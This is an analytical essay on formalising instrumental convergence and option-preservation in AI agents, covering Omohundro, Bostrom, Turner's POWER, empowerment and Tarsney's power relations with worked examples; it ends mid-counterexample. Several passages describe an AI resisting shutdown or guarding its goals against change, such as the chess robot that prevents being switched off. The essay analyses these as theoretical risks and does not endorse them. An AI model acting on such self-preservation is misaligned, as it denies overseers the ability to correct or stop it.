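# Defining the tendency of AI agents to keep their options open

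## What keeping options open means, and whose uncertainty makes it valuable

Option-preservation is the choice of actions that leave more options available later, as a means to some other goal. An option here is a future that an agent can still bring about by some course of action. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't play chess without power, so any plan that lets someone unplug it scores badly against its only goal. Staying switched on keeps every later game possible. Omohundro used this example to argue that even a machine with a harmless purpose would resist its operators unless they designed it very carefully.

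Almost the same reasoning applies if the agent's goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips instead of playing chess. A convergent instrumental goal is one that is useful as a means to a wide range of final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Omohundro (2007) had already made this argument at greater length in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, and he called these tendencies "drives" because they would appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

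The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the observation into the instrumental convergence thesis. It says that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A critic can therefore challenge the thesis by finding many final goals that the supposed means does not serve, or many situations in which it does not help. Bostrom expected an observer to foresee that an agent would pursue a convergent goal, but not how. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare this to playing against a far stronger chess program, where you can guess who will win without being able to guess the program's next move.

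Bostrom's list covers self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. It doesn't name keeping one's options open, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, includes that among the goals people have proposed as convergent. Much of Bostrom's list also looks like ways of keeping options open. An agent that survives can still bring about futures that need its later help, and resources widen the range of things it can bring about. Keeping one's final goals intact is harder to describe this way, because an agent that does so closes off the futures in which it would have wanted something else.

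### Two kinds of model, and the fork

A decision tree models an agent making choices over time. It is a finite diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. The agent starts at the root, picks a branch at each choice point, follows whichever branch chance selects at each chance point, and stops when it reaches an outcome. Each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. When chance is involved, the agent compares options by their expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney uses trees of this kind, with utilities from 0 to 1.

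Most formal work in machine learning uses a Markov decision process, or MDP, instead. The agent moves between states, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent collects numerical rewards along the way. Because it may do so for a very long time, the modeller must also choose a horizon and a discount rate. The horizon is the number of steps over which results count, and it may be finite or infinite. The discount rate, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. A γ near 1 describes a patient agent. In either model, a policy (Tarsney's word is "strategy") is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might reach.

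The choice of model involves an assumption about goals. In a standard MDP, the agent's goal is to maximize a discounted sum of rewards over time. Tarsney objects that a result resting on this assumption gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of final goals. His trees allow any ranking of final outcomes, but they can't represent a process that goes on forever.

A small example, called the fork here, shows most of the difficulties. An agent has two actions, "commit" and "wait". If it commits, it goes to outcome A and stays there for good. If it waits, it spends one step at a hub, then goes to B or C and stays there for good. In a variant called the reversible fork, the agent can also go from the hub to A.

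| Action | Still reachable in the fork | Still reachable in the reversible fork |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | A | A |
| Wait | B, C | A, B, C |

A position is the situation an agent is in after an action, judged by what it can still do from there. In the reversible fork, the hub is clearly the more open position, because it offers every outcome that committing does, plus two more. The comparison is less clear in the fork itself. Waiting leaves two outcomes and committing leaves one, but waiting rules out A, so an agent that wanted A can no longer get it.

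### When spare options are worth nothing

People who say that an agent should keep its options open "because of uncertainty" may mean any of four things. An observer may not know what the agent wants. The agent may not know what it will want or need later. It may not know what its actions will do. Or it may face an opponent whose moves depend on the agent's.

Suppose that none of these applies. The agent has a fixed goal, knows exactly what each action leads to, and is alone. The value to it of a position is then just the utility of the best outcome it can reach from there:

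V(S) = the largest u(x) among the outcomes x in S,

where S is the set of reachable outcomes and u is the agent's utility function. Let A be worth 0.6 to it, B worth 1 and C worth 0.5. It waits, and goes on to B. Now delete C from the hub. The agent still waits, still gets 1, and has no reason to mind. If A is the outcome worth 1, it commits at once and loses nothing by giving up the other two. In the reversible fork it could wait and take A afterwards, but it would gain nothing by doing so, and it would lose something if delay had any cost.

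Adding an outcome to S can never lower V(S), but it raises V(S) only if the agent would choose that outcome. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same reasoning to resources in their model of an agent acting across several regions of a universe. More resources give the agent more freedom of action, so they are never a drawback, but they have positive value only if the agent's best plan includes a step that requires them. Bostrom similarly notes that information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing to an agent that does not value knowledge for itself. His biological example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

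### Learning before choosing

An extra option can become valuable when the agent will learn something before its final choice. Suppose that at the same fork A is worth 0.6 for certain, while one of B and C is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. If it will learn nothing at the hub, B and C are each worth 0.5 on average, so it should take A. If it will learn at the hub which one is good, waiting is worth 1, so it should wait. Deleting C beforehand would lower the value of waiting from 1 to 0.5, even though C is no better than B on average. C is therefore worth 0.5 to this agent, although it was worth nothing to the fully informed one.

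Economists worked out the general formula for this gain while studying decisions about land and investment. The economist Anthony Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, considers a tract of land that its owner can preserve or irreversibly develop, and writes the option value of not developing yet as

E[max] − max[E].

The left term is the expected value of choosing the best course after learning, and the right term is the value of the course that looks best on average beforehand. The difference is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done otherwise. For the choice between B and C in the fork, the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

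*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a less artificial example, in which the owner of a forest can preserve it or develop the land for farming. The value of farming is known, but the value of preserving the forest may turn out high or low. If the owner waits one period, developing yields 140 in either case, while preserving yields 320 if its value is high and 60 if it is low. If we assume for simplicity that the two are equally likely, an owner who waits, learns which is true and then picks the better course can expect 230. An owner who waits but learns nothing does best to preserve the forest, and can expect 190. The option to develop later is therefore worth 40, and only because the owner learns the value of preserving before choosing.

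According to Fisher, the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, and the information has value only because the decision maker is still free to act on it. The OECD chapter likewise requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, so delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. The chapter adds that waiting may also have irreversible effects. A government that delays cutting emissions avoids costs it could never recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. The same is true of the fork, where the agent that waits gives up A.

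The value of flexibility should therefore depend on how much the agent expects to learn. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) build a formal account of flexibility on this relation and apply it to holding liquid assets and delaying investment. The relation does not imply that the value is large. In one of the field studies that the OECD chapter reports, on forests in Costa Rica, option value mattered considerably less to the decision than more ordinary valuation problems, such as what the forests are worth to people elsewhere in the world.

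### What the agent may not know

The agent may be unsure of its own later preferences. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, the economist David Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. He showed that a certain kind of preference for larger sets can be interpreted as uncertainty about future tastes. For example, a diner who doesn't yet know whether they will want fish or meat prefers a menu with both.

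This fits a diner better than it fits the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. The diner wants to satisfy tomorrow's appetite, whatever it turns out to be, but an agent that cares only about its present goal does not care about satisfying a different goal it might have later. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that somehow acquires the goal of burning books. From the book lover's point of view, it should prevent that change, not keep the means to burn books in case its goal changes. Uncertainty about later goals therefore favours open options only if the agent cares now about satisfying whatever goals it will have. Uncertainty about later needs can favour them even if the agent's goal is fixed, because the agent may not yet know which tools the goal will require and so has an ordinary reason to keep several.

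Uncertainty about what actions will do gives a similar reason to keep options open. Suppose the agent values B at 1, A at 0.85 and C at 0.8, and the road from the hub to B is open with probability 0.7. A blocked road counts as 0. If the agent can see at the hub whether the road is open, it goes to B when it can and to C otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, which beats committing to A. Without C, waiting is worth only 0.7, so C makes waiting worthwhile even though the agent never prefers it to B. Learning is needed here as well, because an agent that must choose its road without knowing whether B's is open can get at most 0.8, by going to C, and should commit to A instead.

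Even the rule that extra options do no harm can fail when another agent responds to them. Suppose that in the reversible fork, a partner will help the agent with A only if the agent can no longer leave for B or C. A is worth 1 with the partner's help and 0.3 without it, while B and C are worth 0.5 each. Committing to A yields 1, whereas waiting keeps all three outcomes open but yields only 0.5, from B or C. Omohundro reports a similar case from Carl Shulman, in which an agent rewrites its own goals so that it values retribution even when retaliating harms it, and then lets its rivals see the change. This deters the rivals because the agent can no longer back out of its threat. Bostrom also allows that an agent may have reason to bind itself to keep its promises, and thinks that the whole list of convergent goals may need serious qualification when an agent has powerful rivals.

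An opponent can also make spare options more valuable. If an opponent will block one road out of the hub after the agent arrives, an agent with only B ends up with nothing, while an agent with B and C still gets one of them. An agent that follows a worst-case rule, judging each action by its worst possible outcome, in effect treats nature as such an opponent.

### What the observer may not know

None of this requires anyone to be ignorant of the agent's goal, but the instrumental convergence thesis mostly interests people who don't know it. Bostrom presents the thesis as a way to predict what a superintelligent machine would do when we know virtually nothing about its final goals. Tarsney represents that ignorance by a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another in advance.

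In the fork, an agent can rank A, B and C in six ways, ignoring ties, and B or C comes first in four of them. An observer who thinks all six rankings are equally likely should therefore assign a probability of two thirds to the agent waiting. The agent itself may be certain of its goal and of everything else. If it waits, it does so because it wants B or because it wants C, and the number of outcomes available at the hub doesn't affect its decision. An observer who learns that the agent's designers trained it to want A should no longer predict that it will wait.

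The observer's claim that agents with most goals will choose the more open position can be true even if no agent values openness. It therefore doesn't establish that a particular agent has a reason to keep its options open. That conclusion requires a further assumption about the agent, usually that it will learn before it chooses.

A broader, informal thesis about optionality confuses an agent's own options with the futures open to the world. It holds that any sufficiently advanced intelligence under deep uncertainty has reason to keep many different futures accessible, whatever its final goals. Because the agent cannot foresee its own later abilities, its surroundings or even its values, it should avoid irreversible steps and preserve other independent agents, including humans, as sources of novelty. The argument for avoiding irreversible steps has force when the agent expects to learn.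 But the options that such an agent has reason to keep are its own. The world's accessible futures include one in which somebody switches the chess robot off, and the robot has every reason to prevent it.

The thesis also includes no measure of options. Applying it would require estimating how many genuinely different futures remain open, how they depend on one another, and when a local change affects the whole. One could use proxies instead, such as the diversity of species and cultures, a system's capacity to recover from damage, or the rate at which new ideas appear. But an agent that aimed at a proxy could increase it without keeping any important options open, for instance by producing thousands of trivially different designs.

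A usable definition must therefore specify several things that the informal thesis leaves vague. The first is what to compare, which could be the number of outcomes in reach, the set of them, or the value that some agent could get from them. The second is what inputs the comparison needs. POWER, the measure that Alexander Turner and co-authors devised, needs a probability distribution over goals, for instance, and a discount rate. The third is whether the definition can rank any two positions, including {A} and {B, C}, which have nothing in common. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal yields a complete ranking of the options an agent might face. The fourth is whether the ranking predicts choice, since an agent that wants A will commit, however highly the definition rates the hub.

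## Deciding what counts as an option, and counting options

In the fork, A, B and C are naturally called the options because nothing happens after the agent reaches one of them. In most environments, events continue after the agent reaches a state, so a modeller has to decide what counts as an option before counting anything. Suppose the agent can stay at the hub for as long as it likes, and the only other places it can end up are B and C. Counting those end states gives two options, but counting the paths to them gives infinitely many unless a horizon limits the number of steps, because the agent can leave the hub after any number of steps.

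### End states, paths, visits and lotteries

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe an option by how much time the agent spends in each state. They call this the visit distribution of a policy. For a state x it is

f(x) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × P(the agent is in x at step t),

so later visits count for less. With γ = 0.9, committing at the original fork gives 1 for the starting state and 9 for A. Waiting and then going to B gives 1 for the starting state, 0.9 for the hub and 8.1 for B. Both sets of numbers add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ).

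A policy's value to an agent is the reward in each state multiplied by f, summed over all states. Two policies with the same visit distribution are therefore equally good for every agent whose goal assigns rewards to states. If only the long-run average reward matters, the time spent at the start and at the hub has no effect, and the fork's options are again just A, B and C.

Turner and colleagues' main results also ignore dominated options, which are never uniquely best under any reward function or discount rate. In their example, an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, X and Y, or alternate between them. Suppose it starts in X, γ is 0.9, and X gives a reward of 1 per step while Y gives none. Staying is worth 10 and alternating about 5.3. If the rewards are swapped, moving to Y and staying there is worth 9, and alternating about 4.7. If both states give the same reward, all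 three plans tie. No agent ever needs to alternate, and deleting every dominated option at once would leave every agent's best attainable value unchanged. Counting such options would raise a position's score without increasing what any agent could achieve from it.

This argument works only for goals that attach rewards to states. For an agent that wanted to alternate for its own sake, alternating would be uniquely best, but a modeller could represent that goal only by treating whole paths as options. If goals can rank paths in any way, no path is dominated. Deciding what counts as an option therefore also limits which goals the model can represent.

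When actions have chance results, an option is a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a button at the hub might send the agent to B or C with equal probability. If the agent can also walk to either place, the button is dominated, because its expected utility is midway between those of B and C. If the button is the only way out, the agent could end up at either B or C but has only one option, because it can't choose between them.

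### Ranking sets by the number of alternatives

The simplest measure of a set of options is its size. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, worked out what someone has to accept in order to rank sets this way. Their subject was the value of freedom for its own sake, not as a means to something else. They imposed three conditions on a ranking:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with one alternative each offer equal freedom.
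- Strict monotonicity: two alternatives together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new alternative to two sets, or removing a shared one from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

In the fork, {A} ties with {B} by indifference and {B, C} beats {B} by monotonicity, so {B, C} beats {A}. Independence extends these comparisons to larger sets. Since {A} ties with {C}, adding B to each shows that {A, B} ties with {B, C}, and repeating such swaps shows that any two sets of equal size tie. Since {A, B} beats {A}, adding C to each shows that {A, B, C} beats {A, C}, so each added alternative raises a set's ranking. The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is therefore by number of alternatives, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves called a "naive principle".

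In his survey *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist James Foster (2010) tested how much each condition contributes. He first weakened monotonicity, so that adding a second alternative might leave freedom unchanged. This allowed only one other ranking, in which all sets tie. He then also dropped the part of independence that concerns removing alternatives, which allowed rankings that count alternatives up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. He concluded that indifference between single-option sets contributes the most. Without it, one can still say that a set offers at least as much freedom as any set it contains, but one cannot rank {A} against {B, C}.

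These conditions don't fit an agent with a known goal, which values a set only for its best member. Such an agent may prefer {A} to {C}. If it likes B better than either A or C, adding B to both sets makes them equally valuable, which also breaks independence. The conditions are more reasonable for an observer who knows nothing about the goal. But the count is then implicitly connected with probability because, as Foster points out, giving equal probability to every possible preference ordering can lead to the same ranking.

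### Counting only acceptable futures

A planner usually knows enough to rule some outcomes out. In operational research, Jonathan Rosenhead developed a measure for people who must commit to something now and will make further decisions later. In *An Education in Robustness* (1978), Rosenhead applied it to a 14-year-old girl's choice of examination subjects, judging each combination by the desirable careers it would leave open to her. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of a first commitment i as

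n(S_i) / n(S),

where S is the set of acceptable options at the planning horizon, S_i is the part of S still compatible with that commitment, and n counts members.

Dyson and Oliveira (2007), in *Flexibility, Robustness and Real Options*, consider an electricity company that can buy a gas plant, buy a coal plant or wait, and then faces the same choice again. In one scenario, gas and electricity are both expensive. Every end state except owning no plant is then acceptable, so n(S), the number of acceptable end states, is 5.

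| First decision | End states still reachable | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Buy gas | two gas, one of each, gas only | 3/5 |
| Buy coal | two coal, one of each, coal only | 3/5 |
| Wait | gas only, coal only, no plant | 2/5 |

Each decision leaves three end states reachable, so Pattanaik and Xu's ranking would rank them equally. Waiting scores lowest here because one of its end states is unacceptable. Waiting also rules out owning two plants by the horizon, so it is not the most flexible decision, even though it looks like the least committed.

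The calculation uses no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on the standard of acceptability and on the horizon. Dyson and Oliveira rate two coal plants as the only desirable end state in this scenario and the others as merely acceptable. If the company counted only desirable end states, buying coal would score 1 and the other decisions 0. Under the original standard, but with a third round of decisions and a limit of two plants, waiting can lead to all five acceptable end states and scores 1, while each purchase still scores 3/5.

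Leaving out probabilities does not make the answer neutral either. Buying coal first scores at least as well as the alternatives in all four scenarios, so robustness analysis favours it. For the same company, a conventional decision tree using the company's own probabilities favoured delay, and a calculation using probabilities derived from market prices favoured gas. If different decisions had been most robust in different scenarios, the company would also have needed a way to weigh the scenarios against each other. Rosenhead meant the scores to prompt further thought and did not expect planners to follow them slavishly.

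In the fork, if all three outcomes are acceptable, committing scores 1/3 and waiting scores 2/3. If only A and B are acceptable, both actions score 1/2.

### Empowerment

A count of reachable states also ignores how reliably the agent can choose among them. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005, called empowerment, that takes this into account. Imagine that the agent uses its actions to send a message to someone who sees only the state H steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could convey on average:

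E_H(s) = the maximum, over probability distributions on action sequences, of I(actions; state after H steps),

where the agent starts in s, and I, the mutual information, is how much seeing the later state reduces uncertainty about the actions. The distribution that achieves the maximum is only a device for scoring s. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress, the measure concerns how the agent could affect the world, not what it will do.

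In a deterministic world, each reachable state can carry a different message, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states reachable in H steps. For H = 1, the hub scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the hub of the reversible fork scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and A scores 0. Noise lowers the score. If each road from the hub leads to the intended place 90 per cent of the time and to the other place the rest of the time, the hub scores about 0.53 bits. At 50 per cent it scores 0, even though B and C are both reachable. The calculation requires probabilities for the outcomes of actions, but not for goals.

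Turner and colleagues object that empowerment can give strange results, partly because the horizon H is arbitrary. In one of their cases, the score depends on whether H is odd or even. This also happens in a simple environment where the agent can move from a central state to either of two others, each of which leads straight back. The central state scores 1 bit when H is 1, 0 when H is 2, 1 when H is 3, and keeps alternating as H grows.

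Two positions can also score the same at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control. Suppose the agent passes through one of two middle states and then stops in one of two final states. In the first environment, the middle state determines the final one. In the second, the agent chooses the two independently. Both environments score 1 bit at each step because the agent can reach two states. But only in the second can the agent always get whichever combination of middle and final states it wants. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring influence over whole paths instead, though they prefer their own measure, POWER, which averages what an agent could achieve across many possible goals.

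Recent changes to the definition address part of this problem. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) replace fixed action sequences with skills, which are policies that can react to events, and replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time governed by γ. In the environment that leads back to the centre, the centre then scores γ/(1 + γ) bits, which approaches half a bit as γ approaches 1. The new definition doesn't separate the other pair of environments, which both score γ bits because the receiver still observes only one state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the full path, which separates them, with scores of 1 bit and 2 bits.

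The main theorem that Ji and colleagues prove connects empowerment to visit distributions. Each visit distribution that the agent can produce from its starting state is rescaled to add up to 1. The agent's empowerment is the distance between a central distribution and the farthest of these, with the central distribution chosen to make that distance as small as possible. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Empowerment therefore measures how widely the agent's options are spread, so a hundred skills that produce nearly the same visits add little to it.

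This can identify positions that a map would not. In a small grid world where a key opened extra areas, an agent that Ji and colleagues trained to seek empowerment fetched the key first, then went to the middle of the grid. They also prove that if the modeller draws a reward for each state from a suitably scaled normal distribution, an agent that then picks its best skill can expect a reward of at least about half its empowerment, with empowerment measured in natural-logarithm units.

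However, the position with more empowerment need not be the more useful one. Ji and colleagues compare a position with two targets, each of which the agent can hit with certainty, and a position with three, where it hits the intended target 23 times in 30. The two-target position has 1 bit of empowerment and the other about 0.57, but under their random rewards the expected reward is about 0.80 with two targets and 0.95 with three. Part of this gap arises because Ji and colleagues give the rewards a larger variance in the three-target case. With equal variances, the two-target position would have a slightly higher expected reward. But if the agent hit its intended target 80 per cent of the time, the three-target position would have the higher expected reward even with equal variances, despite its lower empowerment.

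### Splitting one state into a million

All these measures count states, so they depend on what the modeller treats as a separate state. If committing at the fork instead led to a room where the agent put down a grain of sand in any one of a million places and then stayed for good, the result would still be A for almost any purpose. But the scores would change completely if the model treated each position of the grain as a separate state.

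| Measure | Commit, before | Wait, before | Commit, after | Wait, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alternatives | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Robustness, everything acceptable | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.999998 | 0.000002 |
| Empowerment, one step ahead | 0 bits | 1 bit | 19.9 bits | 1 bit |

Leaving out dominated options does not help, because some reward function rewards only grain position 417,206. Unlike a plain count, empowerment stays at zero if the grain falls at random, because the million states then carry no information about the agent's actions. But empowerment still counts differences that don't matter if the agent controls them. As an extreme case, Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous spaces an agent's empowerment can be unlimited even when all its targets lie within a tiny ball, where they have almost equal value under any goal that varies smoothly with distance.

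Critics have traced the problem to the MDP itself. Each state describes the whole world, and the model contains no objects or resources that would show that two states differ only by a grain of sand. It seems a modeller could represent A as one state or a million and get whichever result they wanted.

Turner once accepted this criticism but later rejected it. He argues that once engineers have settled what an agent observes and which actions it can take, the task determines the states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can catch the player and end the game. Someone who claimed that this ending is an astronomical number of different states would be making a checkable claim about how the agent's designers encoded the screen. If the claim were true, Turner adds, optimal agents would tend to get caught, because getting caught would give them so many endings to choose from.

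This is a good answer for a system whose design is known. It is less helpful for a general definition, because engineers can make different sensible design choices that produce different counts. For example, if the state includes a log of all past actions, no two histories lead to the same state. If the agent also always has the same number of actions, every position has equally many futures, even when the agent's robot body is shut in a box and its actions change only the log. Turner accepts the point about the log, but replies that the goals people would give an agent have more structure than arbitrary preferences over the log's contents. He is probably right, but his reply relies on a view about which goals are likely, and a bare count was supposed to avoid relying on such a view.

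Knowing an agent's design also shows us only which states it can tell apart, not which differences matter. With just twenty black-and-white pixels, an agent could distinguish more than a million images.

Researchers who use empowerment often make this choice openly, by deciding which sensors to include. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives the example of location sensors, which restrict the measure to influence over where the agent will be and would not detect the grain of sand. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor readings, which keeps the capacity finite and makes nearly identical states hard to tell apart, but the modeller must then choose the amount of noise as well as the sensors. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculate empowerment from the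 observations that an agent's own model predicts, so changing that model can change the score even if the world stays the same.

### Weighting options by how different they are

A more direct repair is to give near-copies less weight. Let s(x, y) be the similarity of two options, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Give each option a weight p, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the effective number of options as

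D = 1 / (the sum over all pairs x, y of p(x) × p(y) × s(x, y)),

where the pairs include each option paired with itself. With equal weights, five completely different options have an effective number of 5. A million grain positions with a similarity of 0.999 to one another have an effective number of about 1.001. If B and C are completely different, waiting scores 2, so the original verdict on the fork returns.

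With equal weights, however, adding options can lower D. A set containing A and B has a D of 2, but adding 999,999 near-copies of A would lower D almost to 1, the value for A alone. Choosing the weights that maximise D avoids this, much as empowerment maximises over the agent's actions. A and its copies then share about half the weight, B gets the other half, and D stays at about 2. Adding an option can then never lower D, because the new option can be given a weight of zero.

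The modeller still has to specify how similar the options are. Physical distance is a reasonable measure if every goal under consideration varies smoothly with it, as in Ji and colleagues' result about the tiny ball. It fails for a safe with a six-digit lock, which has a million settings, many of them one click apart. An agent that needs what is inside must be able to reach one particular setting, so treating the settings as copies would erase the option that matters. But treating the grain positions as distinct would inflate the count again. The modeller can tell the two cases apart only by knowing something about what agents might want.

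## Comparing sets of options without weighing goals

A modeller can ask whether one position offers everything that another does, without counting options or judging how similar they are. If the first does, an agent loses nothing by choosing it, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney builds a formal theory on this comparison and then tests how far it extends to positions that offer different things.

His trees are finite and the agent cares only about the final outcome, so the model needs no discount rate or infinite horizon. The set of possible outcomes is also finite and has at least three members.

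From any position, each strategy leads to a lottery over outcomes. The agent may choose at random between strategies, so the position's set of lotteries includes every mixture of its members. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes A, B and C. In the fork, committing offers only the corner A. The hub offers the whole edge from B to C, because the agent can go to either place or choose between them at random. The hub of the reversible fork offers the entire triangle. As with plain outcomes, a position is worth as much to an agent as the best lottery it offers.

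### A goal drawn at random

To represent an observer who knows only that the agent has some goal, Tarsney draws the utility function from a probability distribution with three properties:

- Symmetric: swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. An agent is as likely to value A at 1 and B at 0 as the reverse.
- Regular: every region of possible utility assignments that has some volume has a positive probability, so the observer rules nothing out in advance.
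- Almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goal.

He assumes nothing else about the distribution. Most outcomes might be nearly worthless to the agent, or most might be nearly perfect, and the utility of one outcome might carry information about the utility of another. A "random agent" is an agent whose utility function is drawn this way. It maximises expected utility, is certain that it will keep doing so with the same goal, and chooses at random between equally good actions.

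Tarsney then grades any proposed ranking of positions by how likely a random agent is to choose the higher-ranked position when it must choose between two of them. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. The condition must hold for every pair the ranking covers and every distribution with the three properties. The grade is therefore a minimum, and the agent may favor the higher position more strongly in a particular pair.

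### Inclusion and interiority

The simplest of Tarsney's four power relations is inclusion. One position ranks above another if its set of lotteries contains all of the other's and at least one more. This relation is strictly convergent. Take a lottery l that only the larger set contains. The smaller set contains all its own mixtures, so it has no dents or holes, and a straight line in the triangle can separate it from l. Some utility function rises across that line towards l, and an agent with that function prefers l to everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utilities give the same preference, so by regularity such agents have a positive probability. All other agents either prefer the larger set too or are indifferent, because their favourite lottery is already in the smaller set, and choose at random. The random agent therefore chooses the larger set more than half the time,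 but not always.

Interiority closes that gap by requiring the smaller set to lie in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. Suppose an agent with a small budget can raise the probability of any one of three outcomes, A, B or C, to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. With a large budget it can raise that probability to 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. The small-budget lotteries form a triangle strictly inside the large-budget one. An agent that wants only A gets it with probability 0.4 on the small budget and 0.6 on the large one. An agent that is equally happy with A and B, and values C at 0, gets A or B with probability 0.7 on the small budget and 0.8 on the large one.

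This relation is absolutely convergent. Whatever lottery the agent likes best in the smaller set, the larger set lets it move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Only an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes gains nothing from this, and such agents have probability zero. But interiority rarely applies. A lottery that gives some outcome no chance lies on the edge of the triangle, so every lottery in the smaller set must give every outcome some chance.

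### Survival, free information and resources

Tarsney argues that these two relations cover several of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed. Survival is the clearest case. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so its position offers only one lottery. If a surviving agent could produce that lottery by doing nothing, survival ranks above destruction by inclusion, and usually by interiority as well. This assumption is an idealisation, since people may treat an idle machine differently from a destroyed one.

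Free information also enlarges the set of lotteries available to an agent. In the earlier example where one of B and C is worth 1 and the other 0, an agent that must choose without learning which is which gets the good outcome with probability 1/2, whatever it does. If it learns first, it can get the good outcome with any probability from 0 to 1, including 1/2.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the corresponding theorem in 1967. Suppose an agent can make a free observation before choosing an act. Let P(H) be its probability for each hypothesis H about the world, and P(k | H) the probability of observing result k if H is true. Define

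f(j, k) = the sum over hypotheses H of P(H) × P(k | H) × (the utility of act j if H is true),

which is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is k. An agent that acts without looking must choose one act for all results, while an agent that looks can choose a different act for each. The theorem is that

the sum over k of the largest f(j, k) ≥ the largest, over acts j, of the sum over k of f(j, k).

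The left side is at least as large because it takes the best act for each result separately. The two sides are equal only if one act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result. The gap is E[max] − max[E], the quantity Fisher used for the option value of undeveloped land. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931.

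Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants to maximise total net income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't produce a lower total, because it produces at least as much net income in every state.

They also specify that looking is free only if it uses up no money, time or opportunity and doesn't change any event on which the success of an act depends. They argue that the theorem can fail even then. Imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell where it points only to within one position either way. You may buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, and another that pays $1 if it is even, for 60 cents each. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are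 even, so the even bet now seems worth buying, but it loses. The same happens at every position, so if you look first, you are sure to lose 60 cents.

The example depends on the disputed claim that you can perceive something without knowing exactly what evidence you have received. If you knew that a glance had ruled out every position except 52, 53 and 54, you could work out that the hand was at 53. Tarsney's trees exclude this kind of uncertainty, because an agent in them always knows which choice point it has reached. His result about information therefore covers agents that are certain what they have observed, and agents with real sensors may lack that certainty.

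General-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power are supposed to work like the larger budget, by making the agent more effective at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Tarsney considers this application more tenuous than the other two. Interiority would require the resource to help with every possible goal, including goals it would normally be useless for.

### When the positions offer different outcomes

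Most real choices, including the original fork, close off some possibilities and leave others open, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney's remaining two relations handle these cases by ignoring which particular outcomes a position offers. Two positions count as equally powerful if relabelling the outcomes turns one set of lotteries into the other. This is justified by symmetry, because an observer who knows nothing about what the agent wants has no reason to expect it to prefer one labelling to another.

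Permuted inclusion ranks one position above another if its set contains a relabelled copy of the other's, plus something more. The random agent is equally likely to prefer the original set or the copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. The relation is therefore weakly convergent. Tarsney's counterexample shows that it is not strictly convergent:

- Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).
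- Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

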